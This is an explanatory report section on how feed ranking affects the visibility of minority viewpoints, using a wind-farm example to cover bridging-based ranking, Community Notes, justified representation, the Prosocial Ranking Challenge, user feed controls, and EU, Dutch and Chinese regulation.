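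Adding random articles to a list does little to show readers a viewpoint that is rare in the catalogue. If ten of a catalogue's 1,000 articles are by fishers, filling one place in a ten-article list at random will add a fishers' article to about one in every 100 lists. Readers would see more unfamiliar articles, and an evaluator would find more variety overall, but the fishers' exposure would barely change.

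Filling places in the list at random works better for measuring, as in the test for popularity bias, than for widening the range of views. To widen the range, the software could first pick one of the four viewpoints at random and then pick an article that expresses it. The fishers' view would then appear in that place in one list out of four.

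## Ranking by agreement across groups while keeping minority views visible

A platform that doesn't want editors to choose the mix of views can let users decide by counting their likes. Under this populist rule, whatever most people like takes the top positions, and a group that is always outvoted can end up with none. If experts choose instead, the platform may be accused of gatekeeping. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, cite a 2019 survey in which about half of Americans thought fact-checkers were biased. Republicans were much more likely to think so than Democrats.

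Suppose an app has 100 users and three positions to fill. Sixty users (group A) support the wind farm and 40 (group B) oppose it. Post 1 praises the project as planned, post 2 is a fisher's proposal to move the cables, and post 3 calls for cancelling the project.

| Post | Likes in A (of 60) | Likes in B (of 40) | Total likes | Product of approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Build as planned | 56 | 2 | 58 | 0.05 |
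| 2: Move the cables | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 3: Cancel | 1 | 36 | 37 | 0.015 |

Ranking by likes puts post 1 first, although 38 of the 40 opponents don't like it. If group A writes several similar posts, those posts will take all three positions.

### Rewarding approval from both sides

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) use "bridging" for anything that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides. Bridging-based ranking is usually meant to do this by favouring items approved by people who normally disagree.

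One simple version multiplies the approval rates in the two groups. Post 1 scores 56/60 × 2/40, or 0.05, and post 2 scores 30/60 × 20/40, or 0.25, so post 2 moves to the top. Near-total approval in one group can't make up for almost none in the other. Because the formula uses rates rather than counts, the 40 opponents have as much influence as the 60 supporters.

People can approve of a post without agreeing with it. A supporter might like the fisher's post because it is fair and informative, and still want the cables to stay where they are. Engagement ranking might show her only the fishers' insults, but a bridging score would favour their calmer posts. That is the main attraction of bridging for a small group that wants others to hear its case.

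Post 3 comes last under both rules. It is about as one-sided as post 1, but it comes from the smaller group, and almost nobody in group A likes it. A view that is rare in both groups ranks even lower. If three people in A and two in B like a post, it scores 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. Bridging can therefore raise the fishers' most conciliatory post while pushing their main demand to the bottom.

### The Community Notes model, term by term

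The best-known bridging system is Community Notes, which Twitter launched in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and rate one another's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. It doesn't ask raters about their politics. Instead, it uses matrix factorisation, the method from the Netflix contest, to infer their positions from their past ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) gives the formula:

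predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is a baseline that is the same for every rating.
- i_u is the rater's leniency, which is higher for people who call most notes helpful.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale of disagreement. Their product raises the prediction if both are on the same side and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness after the other terms have accounted for leniency and taking sides. X requires at least 0.40.

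The software fits all these values to the ratings. Suppose 90 raters are at +0.8 on the scale and 10 are at −0.8, and μ + i_u is 0.3 for all of them. The 90 call a note helpful and the 10 call it unhelpful. Setting f_n to 0.625 and i_n to 0.2 predicts every rating exactly, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. The note has 90% approval, but its helpfulness, i_n, is only 0.2, so X doesn't publish it.

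If 80% of the raters on each side call another note helpful and the rest call it unhelpful, its position is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.5, so it passes. X previously required 84% of raters to call a note helpful, so it would have published the first note and rejected the second.

The real calculation also pulls i_n towards zero when a note has few ratings. This protects against chance and against small groups who coordinate their ratings, but *Needs More Ratings* (2026) identifies it as the main barrier to publication. Among 529,847 notes that failed only the 0.40 test, 33.7% had ratings favourable enough to pass but too few of them. X recalculates the model every hour, using about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters.

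### What happened when X stopped counting votes

X switched from majority rule to bridging on 28 February 2022. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the change. Before it, the network of who rated whom split into two large clusters. Afterwards the network was more fragmented, and its modularity (a measure of how cleanly a network divides into clusters) fell from 0.85 to 0.56. Contributors disagreed more often, with the share of negative interactions rising from 32% to 39%, but less along the old dividing line.

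The researchers suggest that the negativity may come from how new contributors earn the right to write notes. New contributors must give ratings that match each note's eventual outcome, and pointing out a flaw takes less work than checking that a note's sources support it.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at X could have caused the difference. Contributors active in both periods showed the same pattern, so newcomers are unlikely to explain all of it. The evidence that the notes improved is weaker. Ten evaluators gave 80 notes written after the switch an average score of 28.8, compared with 15.5 for 80 notes written before it, but a gap that large could easily be due to chance.

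Requiring agreement also means fewer notes appear. Only about 13% of posts with at least one note have a note on display, and it appears 26 hours after the post on average. Reposts on X have a half-life of about six hours, so if that rate holds, about 95% of them have happened by then. Notes reduce reposts once they appear, and early studies found them about as accurate as professional fact-checks, so their main weakness is that they reach few posts and arrive late.

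Meta modelled its notes programme on X's and also uses bridging, according to *Community Notes* (2025). TikTok has announced a test of a similar feature called Footnotes, cited in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026). None of these systems can make up for notes that nobody writes. If no volunteer knows or cares about fishing grounds, a false post about them gets no note.

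### Guaranteeing something for every large group

Bridging scores each post separately, so it can fill a list with posts that please the same people. Research on electing committees offers a rule for judging the list as a whole, called justified representation. Suppose a list of k posts is shown to n users. If a group of at least n ÷ k users all like the same post, at least one user in that group must like something on the list.

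In the wind farm example, n ÷ k is 100 ÷ 3, so the rule protects groups of 34 or more. Suppose three posts similar to post 1 fill the list, and the same 58 people like all of them. At most two of the 36 opponents who like post 3 are among those 58. So at least 34 of the 36 like nothing on the list, which breaks the guarantee.

A simple procedure prevents this:

1. Find the post that appeals to the most users who don't yet have anything they like on the list. If at least 34 of them like it, add it.
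2. Repeat until no post qualifies.
3. Fill the remaining positions using any other score.

Post 1, which 58 people like, goes in first. Of the remaining 42, at least 34 like post 3, so it goes in next. No other post now qualifies, so the app can use the bridging score to fill the last position with post 2. All three views appear without anyone having to decide in advance which ones deserved a place.

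The rule keeps large groups of people from being left with nothing they like, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular viewpoint will appear. For example, the app could start with three posts like post 1 and replace just one of them with post 2. At most 24 people would then have nothing they like, so the list would satisfy the rule without post 3.

The rule does little for very small groups. With 100 users and ten positions, it protects only groups of ten or more. If only three users share the fishers' view, the list would need 34 positions before the rule applied to them. An operator who wants a rarer view to appear still has to reserve a place for it.

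### Tests on a deliberation platform

On the Remesh platform, people answer a question in their own words and vote on some of one another's answers. In 2025, Manon Revel and colleagues used Remesh discussions about campus protests to test justified representation. They picked the top eight answers to each question, with and without requiring justified representation, and counted the participants who approved of none of the eight.

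| Comments ranked by | Left with nothing, no guarantee | Left with nothing, with guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Total approval | 18% | 5% |
| Approval across left, centre and right | 15% | 4% |
| Wording that software rates as constructive | 4% | 2% |

The guarantee barely lowered the scores each method was designed to maximise. It also improved representation for the left, the centre and the right, although the procedure uses no political labels. Ranking by approval across political groups left out almost as many people as ranking by total approval, perhaps because the same participants in each political group kept getting comments they liked.

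*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) found that one or two popular comments were typically enough to satisfy that guarantee, so it placed no restriction on about three-quarters of the list. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, assigns each user to one comment and divides the users as equally as possible among the comments. In the wind farm example, each of the three posts would represent 33 or 34 people.

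Hafid and colleagues compared several methods on six questions about protests, also from Remesh. They focused on two for which five randomly chosen comments left more than 20% of participants with nothing they approved of. Ranking by total approval represented people no better than random choice, and sometimes worse. Bridging did better, but usually not as well as the methods with a guarantee. It also required information about participants' politics.

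No method was best on every measure. Choosing comments that were as different as possible covered the range of opinion best, but offered no guarantee to any group. The researchers' own method, which adds a preference for dissimilar comments to the balanced rule, gave the best compromise for lists of up to about five comments.

Both studies used Remesh data on protests, which limits how much they support each other. Remesh participants vote on only a few answers, so software had to predict most of the approvals. Hafid's team got similar results with complete votes from a British citizens' assembly, but those data had no political labels, so the team couldn't use them to test bridging. Both studies also set a low standard for counting someone as represented. A person who approves of a comment saying that protests should be peaceful counts as represented even if the list leaves out the reason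 she protests. Nobody has yet shown these lists to readers to see how they react.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest test of bridging in ordinary feeds is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stray and colleagues ran without the platforms' help. They recruited 9,386 American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. A browser extension changed the participants' feeds on all three sites between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included the presidential election. Two in seven people were assigned to a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking. The rest were assigned at random to one of five rankers, three of which came from a competition among researchers:

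- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that software rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and similar material.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that defied expectations, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
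- Diverse Approval replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model predicted both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- Add News, mentioned earlier, inserted posts from credible news outlets, up to 15% of the feed.

Every feed, including the control group's, passed through the same server with the same delay, so slower loading can't explain the results.

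The table shows each ranker's effect compared with the control group. Polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Affective polarisation | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
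| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The overall fall in affective polarisation is small but not trivial. The gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100, equal to roughly two and a half years of the long-term American increase. That change alone isn't significant at the 5% level, but the fall is significant on an index that also includes how comfortable people are with having friends in each party.

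The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance. They found no significant overall effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about the other party's support for it. Add News didn't detectably increase knowledge, though its designers hoped it would.

With so many outcomes, one significant result could be luck. The p-value for polarisation is about 0.02, and the strictest correction for ten tests would require 0.005. All five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, which is reassuring, but less so than the same result from five separate experiments, because the rankers share a control group. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, but people in the treated groups were no more likely to drop out than people in the control group.

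People also scored slightly worse on an index of their experiences on social media, which combines questions about learning something useful, making meaningful connections, and seeing things that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Both add posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow, and news can be upsetting, but the researchers don't know what caused the decline.

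The figures for time matter because companies often argue that a less divisive feed would drive users away. Four of the five rankers increased time on X, so X's own ranking evidently wasn't maximising time for these users. The overall increase of 0.32 minutes needs some caution, however, because the published totals for time nearly match the results for the two Uprank Bridging rankers alone, and a simple average of all five rankers gives an increase on X of only 0.13 minutes.

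Diverse Approval comes closest to the bridging idea, but it had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation and cut time on X by about a sixth. This isn't a fair test of ranking by agreement, because it used GPT-4o-mini's predictions of what the average member of each party would like instead of votes from divided groups. The team didn't systematically check those predictions.

The two rankers with significant effects on polarisation demoted hostile posts and added credible news. This fits Piccardi's finding that hostility matters, but the differences between the rankers are too small to show which is best. The experiment is good evidence that feeds can be made slightly less polarising, but only weak evidence for using cross-party approval to do it.

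The researchers expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, on phones as well as computers, because people who post would then have a reason to write differently. That seems plausible, though they might also learn to imitate whatever the rankers promote. The experiment measured people's attitudes, not the range of views in their feeds, so it can't show whether any of the rankers made minority views more visible.

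### Does bridging reward bland posts?

Almost everyone likes puppies, so a puppy video could get a better bridging score than any post about the wind farm. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge this risk and say that nobody knows how often people on opposite sides approve of the same serious post. A platform can reduce the problem by comparing posts only with others on the same issue, or by replacing political posts only with other political posts, as Diverse Approval did.

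Bland posts can still rank high within an issue. "We need clean energy and healthy seas" might get likes from both sides even though readers learn nothing from it. An evaluator can check for this by listing the arguments in the top posts before and after the ranking change. If the number of different arguments falls while approval rises, the ranking is probably favoring vague posts.

Some critics object to the goal of bridging itself, because conflict can drive social change and a campaign that demands something unpopular may have to offend people before it persuades them. Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging should make conflict more constructive, not remove it. But a score that rewards approval may rank a justified demand as low as a gratuitous insult, since both can get few likes from the other side.

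### Who decides which divisions count?

Bridging works only across the groups that the software identifies. If the app divided its 100 users into 50 left-wing and 50 right-wing voters, but each group was split over the wind farm, bridging would not work between the wind farm's supporters and opponents.

| Post | Likes on the left (of 50) | Likes on the right (of 50) | Product of approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
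| 1: Build as planned | 30 | 28 | 0.34 |
| 2: Move the cables | 25 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 3: Cancel | 20 | 17 | 0.14 |

The posts and their total likes are the same as before, but post 1 is back at the top. When the line dividing people has little to do with the dispute, bridging ranks posts as majority rule would. Community Notes learns its dividing line from ratings instead of using fixed party labels. But according to *Two Fault Lines*, X allows only one line for all subjects, to avoid fitting the model to noise, and expects to add more as its data grow. A line that mostly reflects national politics may not capture a dispute between a fishing port and the capital.

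Groups that disagree about most things can share a prejudice. If voters in both parties look down on fishers, a post mocking fishers could score very highly. Bridging protects the smaller of two recognised sides, but it can leave a third group worse off. The platform therefore needs separate rules against abuse, and it should publish the groups or scales its ranking uses so that outsiders can test different ones.

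### Gaming the score

People who know that cross-group approval counts have a reason to fake it. A campaign could create accounts that rate like its opponents for several months, then use them to approve its own posts. The formula would treat these approvals as rare agreement and give them more weight than ordinary support.

*Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study of coordinated manipulation of such systems, lists several of X's defences, including software that looks for groups of accounts that rate together and a waiting period in which a note that seems helpful collects more ratings. Waiting longer makes manipulation harder but delays honest notes, which already tend to arrive after most of the reposts. A ranking for ordinary feeds would have less time to collect ratings, since a post may be out of date within hours.

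### A simulation with limited gains

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested six proposed remedies on a simulated platform. They created 500 users based on American survey respondents and used a language model to choose what each user posted, reposted and followed. Each timeline held five posts from accounts the user followed and five from other accounts. They ran each version of the simulation five times.

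Without any remedy, about 8% of the links between users with a party affiliation crossed party lines. A ranking that favoured empathetic and reasoned posts raised this to about 13%, the largest improvement among the six remedies. It was also the only remedy that substantially weakened the tendency for more partisan users to attract more followers and reposts. But it concentrated attention slightly more on a few high-scoring posts, which could make rare views less visible. Showing more posts from the other party had little effect on any outcome.

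A newest-first feed spread attention much more equally, lowering the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51, but it gave partisan users a larger advantage.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in how reposting builds networks, and that changing the ranking may not be enough. The simulation gives only modest support for this. One of the five runs without a remedy had as many cross-party links as the average run with bridging, so part of the improvement could be due to chance. The bridging version also scored posts by their wording rather than by who approved of them, so it provides little evidence about ranking by votes across groups.

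The researchers describe their estimates as upper limits because they applied each remedy more strongly than a real company would. That holds only if the simulated users react as people do, and the researchers call their findings a starting point. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses simulated users more cautiously, to compare candidate interventions before testing them on people. This seems sensible, since just recruiting and paying participants for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge cost more than $400,000.

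### Combining the rules in one list

An operator can combine bridging and representation. For a ten-article list on the wind farm, the software could first use the representation procedure to make sure that every group making up at least a tenth of readers gets at least one article. It could then reserve one place for views too rare for that rule to protect, and fill the remaining places by bridging score. A person would have to decide which views qualify for the reserved place, so the gatekeeping objection would apply again, but only to one of the ten places.

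If the app then sorts the ten articles by bridging score, the fishers' article will probably rank last. Rotating the reserved article through the top positions would give it more exposure. The operator can compare each viewpoint's share of exposure before and after the change, and ask the fishers whether the article shown makes the case they wanted to make.

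## Giving users control and meeting legal duties

A platform can let users choose how it ranks their feeds. In the European Union, the largest platforms must offer at least one alternative to personalised ranking. These controls help only the people who use them, and companies publish few figures on how many do.

### Newest first

The simplest control is a switch that replaces the ranked feed with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Only a minority of users seems to switch when the ranked feed is the default. In Gauthier's experiment on X, 24% of the participants who finished had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

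In a 2026 poll, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) notes that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age, and suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it. But people who already like algorithmic feeds may spend more time on them, and the headline figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

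A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, so it is not neutral. Suppose a reader follows ten accounts. The wind company posts eleven times a day, and the other nine, including the fishers' cooperative, post once each. The company supplies 55% of her feed and the fishers 5%. If the fishers post at five in the morning and she reads only the ten newest posts each evening, she may never see their posts. A ranked feed can limit repeated posts by one author, as X's does.

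It also favours the accounts people already follow. A reader who doesn't follow the cooperative will see its posts only if someone she follows shares them. If years of recommendations shaped her list of accounts, she keeps that list when she switches.

Switching to a chronological feed seems to widen the range of views people see on some platforms but not others. In the studies described earlier, Facebook users saw more content from politically mixed sources after switching, but Twitter's chronological timelines contained less content from the opposing political side than its ranked ones.

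Australia's government has moved to make chronological feeds the default. Hutchinson (2026) points out in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that this could serve as a trial for other countries. A default also reaches people who never open the settings.

### Sliders for topic and stance

TikTok gives users a short list of broad topics, such as travel or current affairs, and lets them choose to see more or less of each. A reader could use this to get more news, but not to ask for the fishers' point of view.

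In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested sliders for political stance as well as topic. In late 2021, 102 American voters first gave their opinions on eleven topics, such as abortion, guns and taxes. A recommender used those answers to choose news articles and kept learning as each person voted 30 articles up or down, which took about an hour.

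Half the participants could only vote. The other half could also open a page that showed the average political stance of their recommendations on each topic and each topic's share of the list. They could change both with sliders, and the software sent them to this page after every five articles.

The researchers compared each person's 200 top-ranked articles at the start and the end. They scored stance from −2 (extreme liberal) to 2 (extreme conservative) and measured extremeness as the distance from zero. They measured variety as the entropy of the five stances, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

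| Change during the session | Votes only | Votes and sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Extremeness, everyone | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Extremeness, people who started low | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Extremeness, people who started in the middle | −0.12 | −0.43 |
| Extremeness, people who started high | −0.01 | −0.40 |
| Variety, everyone | −0.16 | −0.17 |

People with sliders seem to have used them to move away from both very partisan and very moderate news. Variety fell by about the same amount in both groups, so the sliders didn't prevent the narrowing. A feed can become less extreme and less varied at the same time. For example, ten articles spread evenly over the five stances have an extremeness of 1.2 and the maximum variety, while ten centrist articles score zero on both.

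The fall in variety is the firmest result. The overall difference in extremeness between the two groups wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10). The differences within the three subgroups were significant, but each subgroup had only 34 people, and none of those differences passes the stricter threshold the researchers calculated for testing several hypotheses. An hour of paid reading may also differ from months of ordinary use.

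The sliders' design could explain part of the fall. Each slider sets an average, so a reader who wants both sides of the abortion debate and sets it to the middle may get centrist articles instead. Liu and colleagues suggest letting people ask for several stances on the same topic, but warn that this would complicate the interface. Participants with sliders already enjoyed the system less than those without.

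The study also gives a reason to show people the stances of the articles they see. Participants who could only vote agreed that they had seen diverse articles, but their agreement dropped substantially after the researchers showed them a chart of the articles' stances. Reading such a chart takes users very little effort, though the study didn't test whether seeing it changes what people read next.

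In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a mock-up of TikTok with sliders that control how users' data affects their recommendations. Users could, for instance, reduce the influence of their age and location, or make recent behaviour count more than old behaviour. The 19 people who tried the mock-up said it helped them understand and influence recommendations. It wasn't connected to a real recommender, so the test couldn't show whether the sliders would have widened the range of views in anyone's feed.

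### Asking in plain language

A language model can let people describe the feed they want. On Threads, Meta's text-based app, a user can ask for more or less of something by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo", and the feed changes for three days.

A written request can be much more specific than a slider. A reader could ask for posts by people who would lose from the wind farm, and discover the fishers even if she hadn't thought of them. But she could just as easily ask for no more complaints about it. Conversation also takes effort, and Wu and colleagues note that it suits searching for a particular item better than casual browsing.

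A request that affects only re-ranking can't bring in posts that retrieval missed. An evaluator can test for this by requesting a view known to exist on the platform and counting the relevant posts that appear.

### Feeds built by other people

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets anyone build a feed by running a program that selects and orders posts from the public stream. When a user opens that feed, Bluesky's app gets the list from the program, fetches the posts and applies moderation before displaying them. Users can save several feeds and switch between them.

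The builder of a Bluesky feed chooses which posts to include and how to rank them. A local newspaper could make a feed of all the posts about the wind farm and reserve one place in ten for the fishers, without Bluesky changing its own ranking. Bluesky users have built tens of thousands of feeds, but that number doesn't measure how many people read them. Newcomers start with the feeds that Bluesky provides.

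How feed choice affects variety depends on what people pick. A supporter of wind power who subscribes only to a feed of wind-industry news has narrowed her own view, which is selective exposure even though software does the sorting. Many readers may also choose the same few feeds, which would make the builders of those feeds gatekeepers. An evaluator can measure the range of viewpoints across all the feeds a person opens in a week, and the share of all reading that goes to the ten largest feeds.

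### Using the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some controls compulsory. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a group that has included TikTok since April 2023, according to *TikTok under the DSA* (2026). The Act doesn't set a required mix of viewpoints. Someone who suspects that a large platform is narrowing debate can still use it, in roughly this order:

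1. Read the explanation of the ranking. Under Article 27, a platform must state in plain language which criteria matter most in its recommendations and why. This may reveal that replies count, but it needn't reveal that a reply counts ten times as much as a like.
2. Try the option without profiling, which Article 38 requires for each recommender on a very large service. This option doesn't have to be chronological. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, so it avoids personalisation but could still leave out rare views.
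3. Read the company's risk assessment. Under Article 34, the company must examine each year how its services, including its recommenders, might harm civic discourse, elections, media pluralism and people's well-being, among other things. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing the recommender.
4. Apply for data. Under Article 40, independent researchers whom a national regulator has approved can request internal data to study these risks. For the wind farm, a useful request would cover how many posts from each viewpoint existed, how many became candidates, how many appeared on screens and how many people opened.
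5. Complain to the national regulator or go to court.

The third step has so far produced little about political variety. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by two European civil-society groups, found no substantive progress in how the November 2025 reports dealt with civic discourse and elections.

Researchers have also had difficulty getting data. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, accused TikTok in October 2025 of failing to give researchers adequate access. That December it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, as Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026) reports. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* counts 58 formal requests for information under the Act and 15 investigations. Only three of the investigations had ended, two in binding commitments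 and one in a fine.

### The case against TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaks the Act. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed can draw people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, which can damage their mental health. The case isn't about political views, so it isn't a finding that TikTok creates political filter bubbles.

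Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators used internal documents and analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. Officials said that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. They kept their exact tests secret to stop platforms from preparing for them, so outsiders can't yet check the results.

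TikTok already tries to break up runs of similar videos, a method it calls dispersion. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) points out that TikTok doesn't state in its risk report how much repetition it tolerates. TikTok partly based its rating of the remaining risk on how many rule-breaking videos it removed. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so those removals don't show whether dispersion works. A better test would be to count how often a user gets a fifth video on the same theme, with and without dispersion.

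The Commission wants TikTok to test its algorithm regularly, make its controls easier to use, and rely more on what users explicitly say they want, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). TikTok replied that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements and that the app gives users "direct and intuitive control". TikTok can challenge the evidence before any final decision. Its owner, ByteDance, risks a fine of up to 6% of its yearly global turnover.

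Relying on stated preferences may suit a teenager who wants fewer videos about dieting, but it wouldn't necessarily widen political debate. In Milli's audit, ranking by stated preference mostly removed tweets from the other political side. A regulator who wanted to use this approach for politics would have to test its effect on viewpoints separately.

### Bits of Freedom against Meta

In 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over the feed settings on Facebook and Instagram. Both apps offered a feed without profiling, but they switched users who chose it back to the personalised feed when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. On 2 October, the Amsterdam District Court found that this violated the Digital Services Act and ordered Meta to preserve users' choice (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*).

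SpaceDaily reports that the court gave Meta two weeks to comply, partly because of the national election on 29 October, and set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it fundamentally disagreed with the ruling, and it appealed. It won a limited postponement, according to Bits of Freedom (2025). DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) reports that Meta changed the apps for Dutch users in January 2026.

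The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order on 10 March 2026. Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) reports that Meta said it would challenge the ruling further. The appeal court also raised the maximum penalty to €10 million, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds*. In *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), Bits of Freedom describes how it then spent months using Meta's apps to check whether the company was obeying the order.

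The case shows that a small organisation can enforce the Act without waiting for the Commission. It gave users a lasting choice of feed, but the court didn't have to decide whether either feed shows a wider range of views. Since the design change was for Dutch users, researchers could now study this by comparing people in the Netherlands with Dutch-speaking Belgians before and after January 2026, using data requested under Article 40. They should include everyone in both groups, not just the people who switched.

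### China's rules on information cocoons

Chinese regulators call the problem "information cocoons", a term Sunstein coined in 2006. Under rules in force since March 2022, companies that run recommenders must let users turn off personalisation and choose or delete the labels it uses. The rules also encourage companies to remove duplicates and break up runs of similar items. In November 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies began a three-month campaign telling platforms to build safeguards against cocoons, make recommendations more varied, and stop pushing near-identical content that keeps people hooked.

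These measures go further than the EU's because they require companies to vary what they show. But the 2022 rules also require companies to uphold "mainstream values" and to display content that fits those values prominently, such as on home pages and in lists of trending searches. A company can therefore comply with a feed that covers cooking, football and space travel but contains no criticism of the government, and an evaluator who measured only the variety of topics would record an improvement.

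### Does a duty to show diverse views threaten free expression?

China's rules illustrate the main objection, that whoever defines diversity gains power over what people see. A minister who supports the wind farm could decide that the debate has two legitimate sides, cheap energy and protecting birds. A platform could then satisfy the law without showing the fishers' case.

A duty of balance can also discourage debate. From 1949 to 1987, US regulators required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and include contrasting views. They dropped this "fairness doctrine" partly because they concluded that it led stations to avoid controversial issues. Similarly, a platform that risks a fine for unbalanced coverage of the wind farm could show less about it from all sides.

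American law now makes it very hard to require private platforms to show a range of views. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. The majority left open whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

Defenders of regulation reply that companies already decide which views spread, and that free expression includes the freedom to receive information. Both points are true, but they are better arguments for giving users and researchers more power than for letting officials choose the mix of views. Duties to provide disclosure, data access and a feed without profiling don't require officials to decide which opinions deserve space, so the objection to regulation is weak in those cases.

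The objection has more force against Articles 34 and 35. "Civic discourse" is a vague term, and a cautious company might demote the fishers' angriest posts to make its risk report look better. The US government has criticised European enforcement as censorship, as Tuoi Tre News' *TikTok charged for breaching EU rules with app's addictive features* notes. In the TikTok case, European officials stressed that they weren't asking the company to remove content. Even so, a rule against repetition reduces the audience for some lawful videos. The case for accepting that smaller audience is stronger when a child is getting hundreds of videos about dieting than when an adult is reading one side of a planning dispute.

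A government that wants to widen debate without quotas could require platforms to report how much exposure each viewpoint loses at each stage. Independent researchers would choose the viewpoints and publish their labels, so the fishers could object if they were left out. No platform would have to show the fishers' posts to satisfy a regulator.
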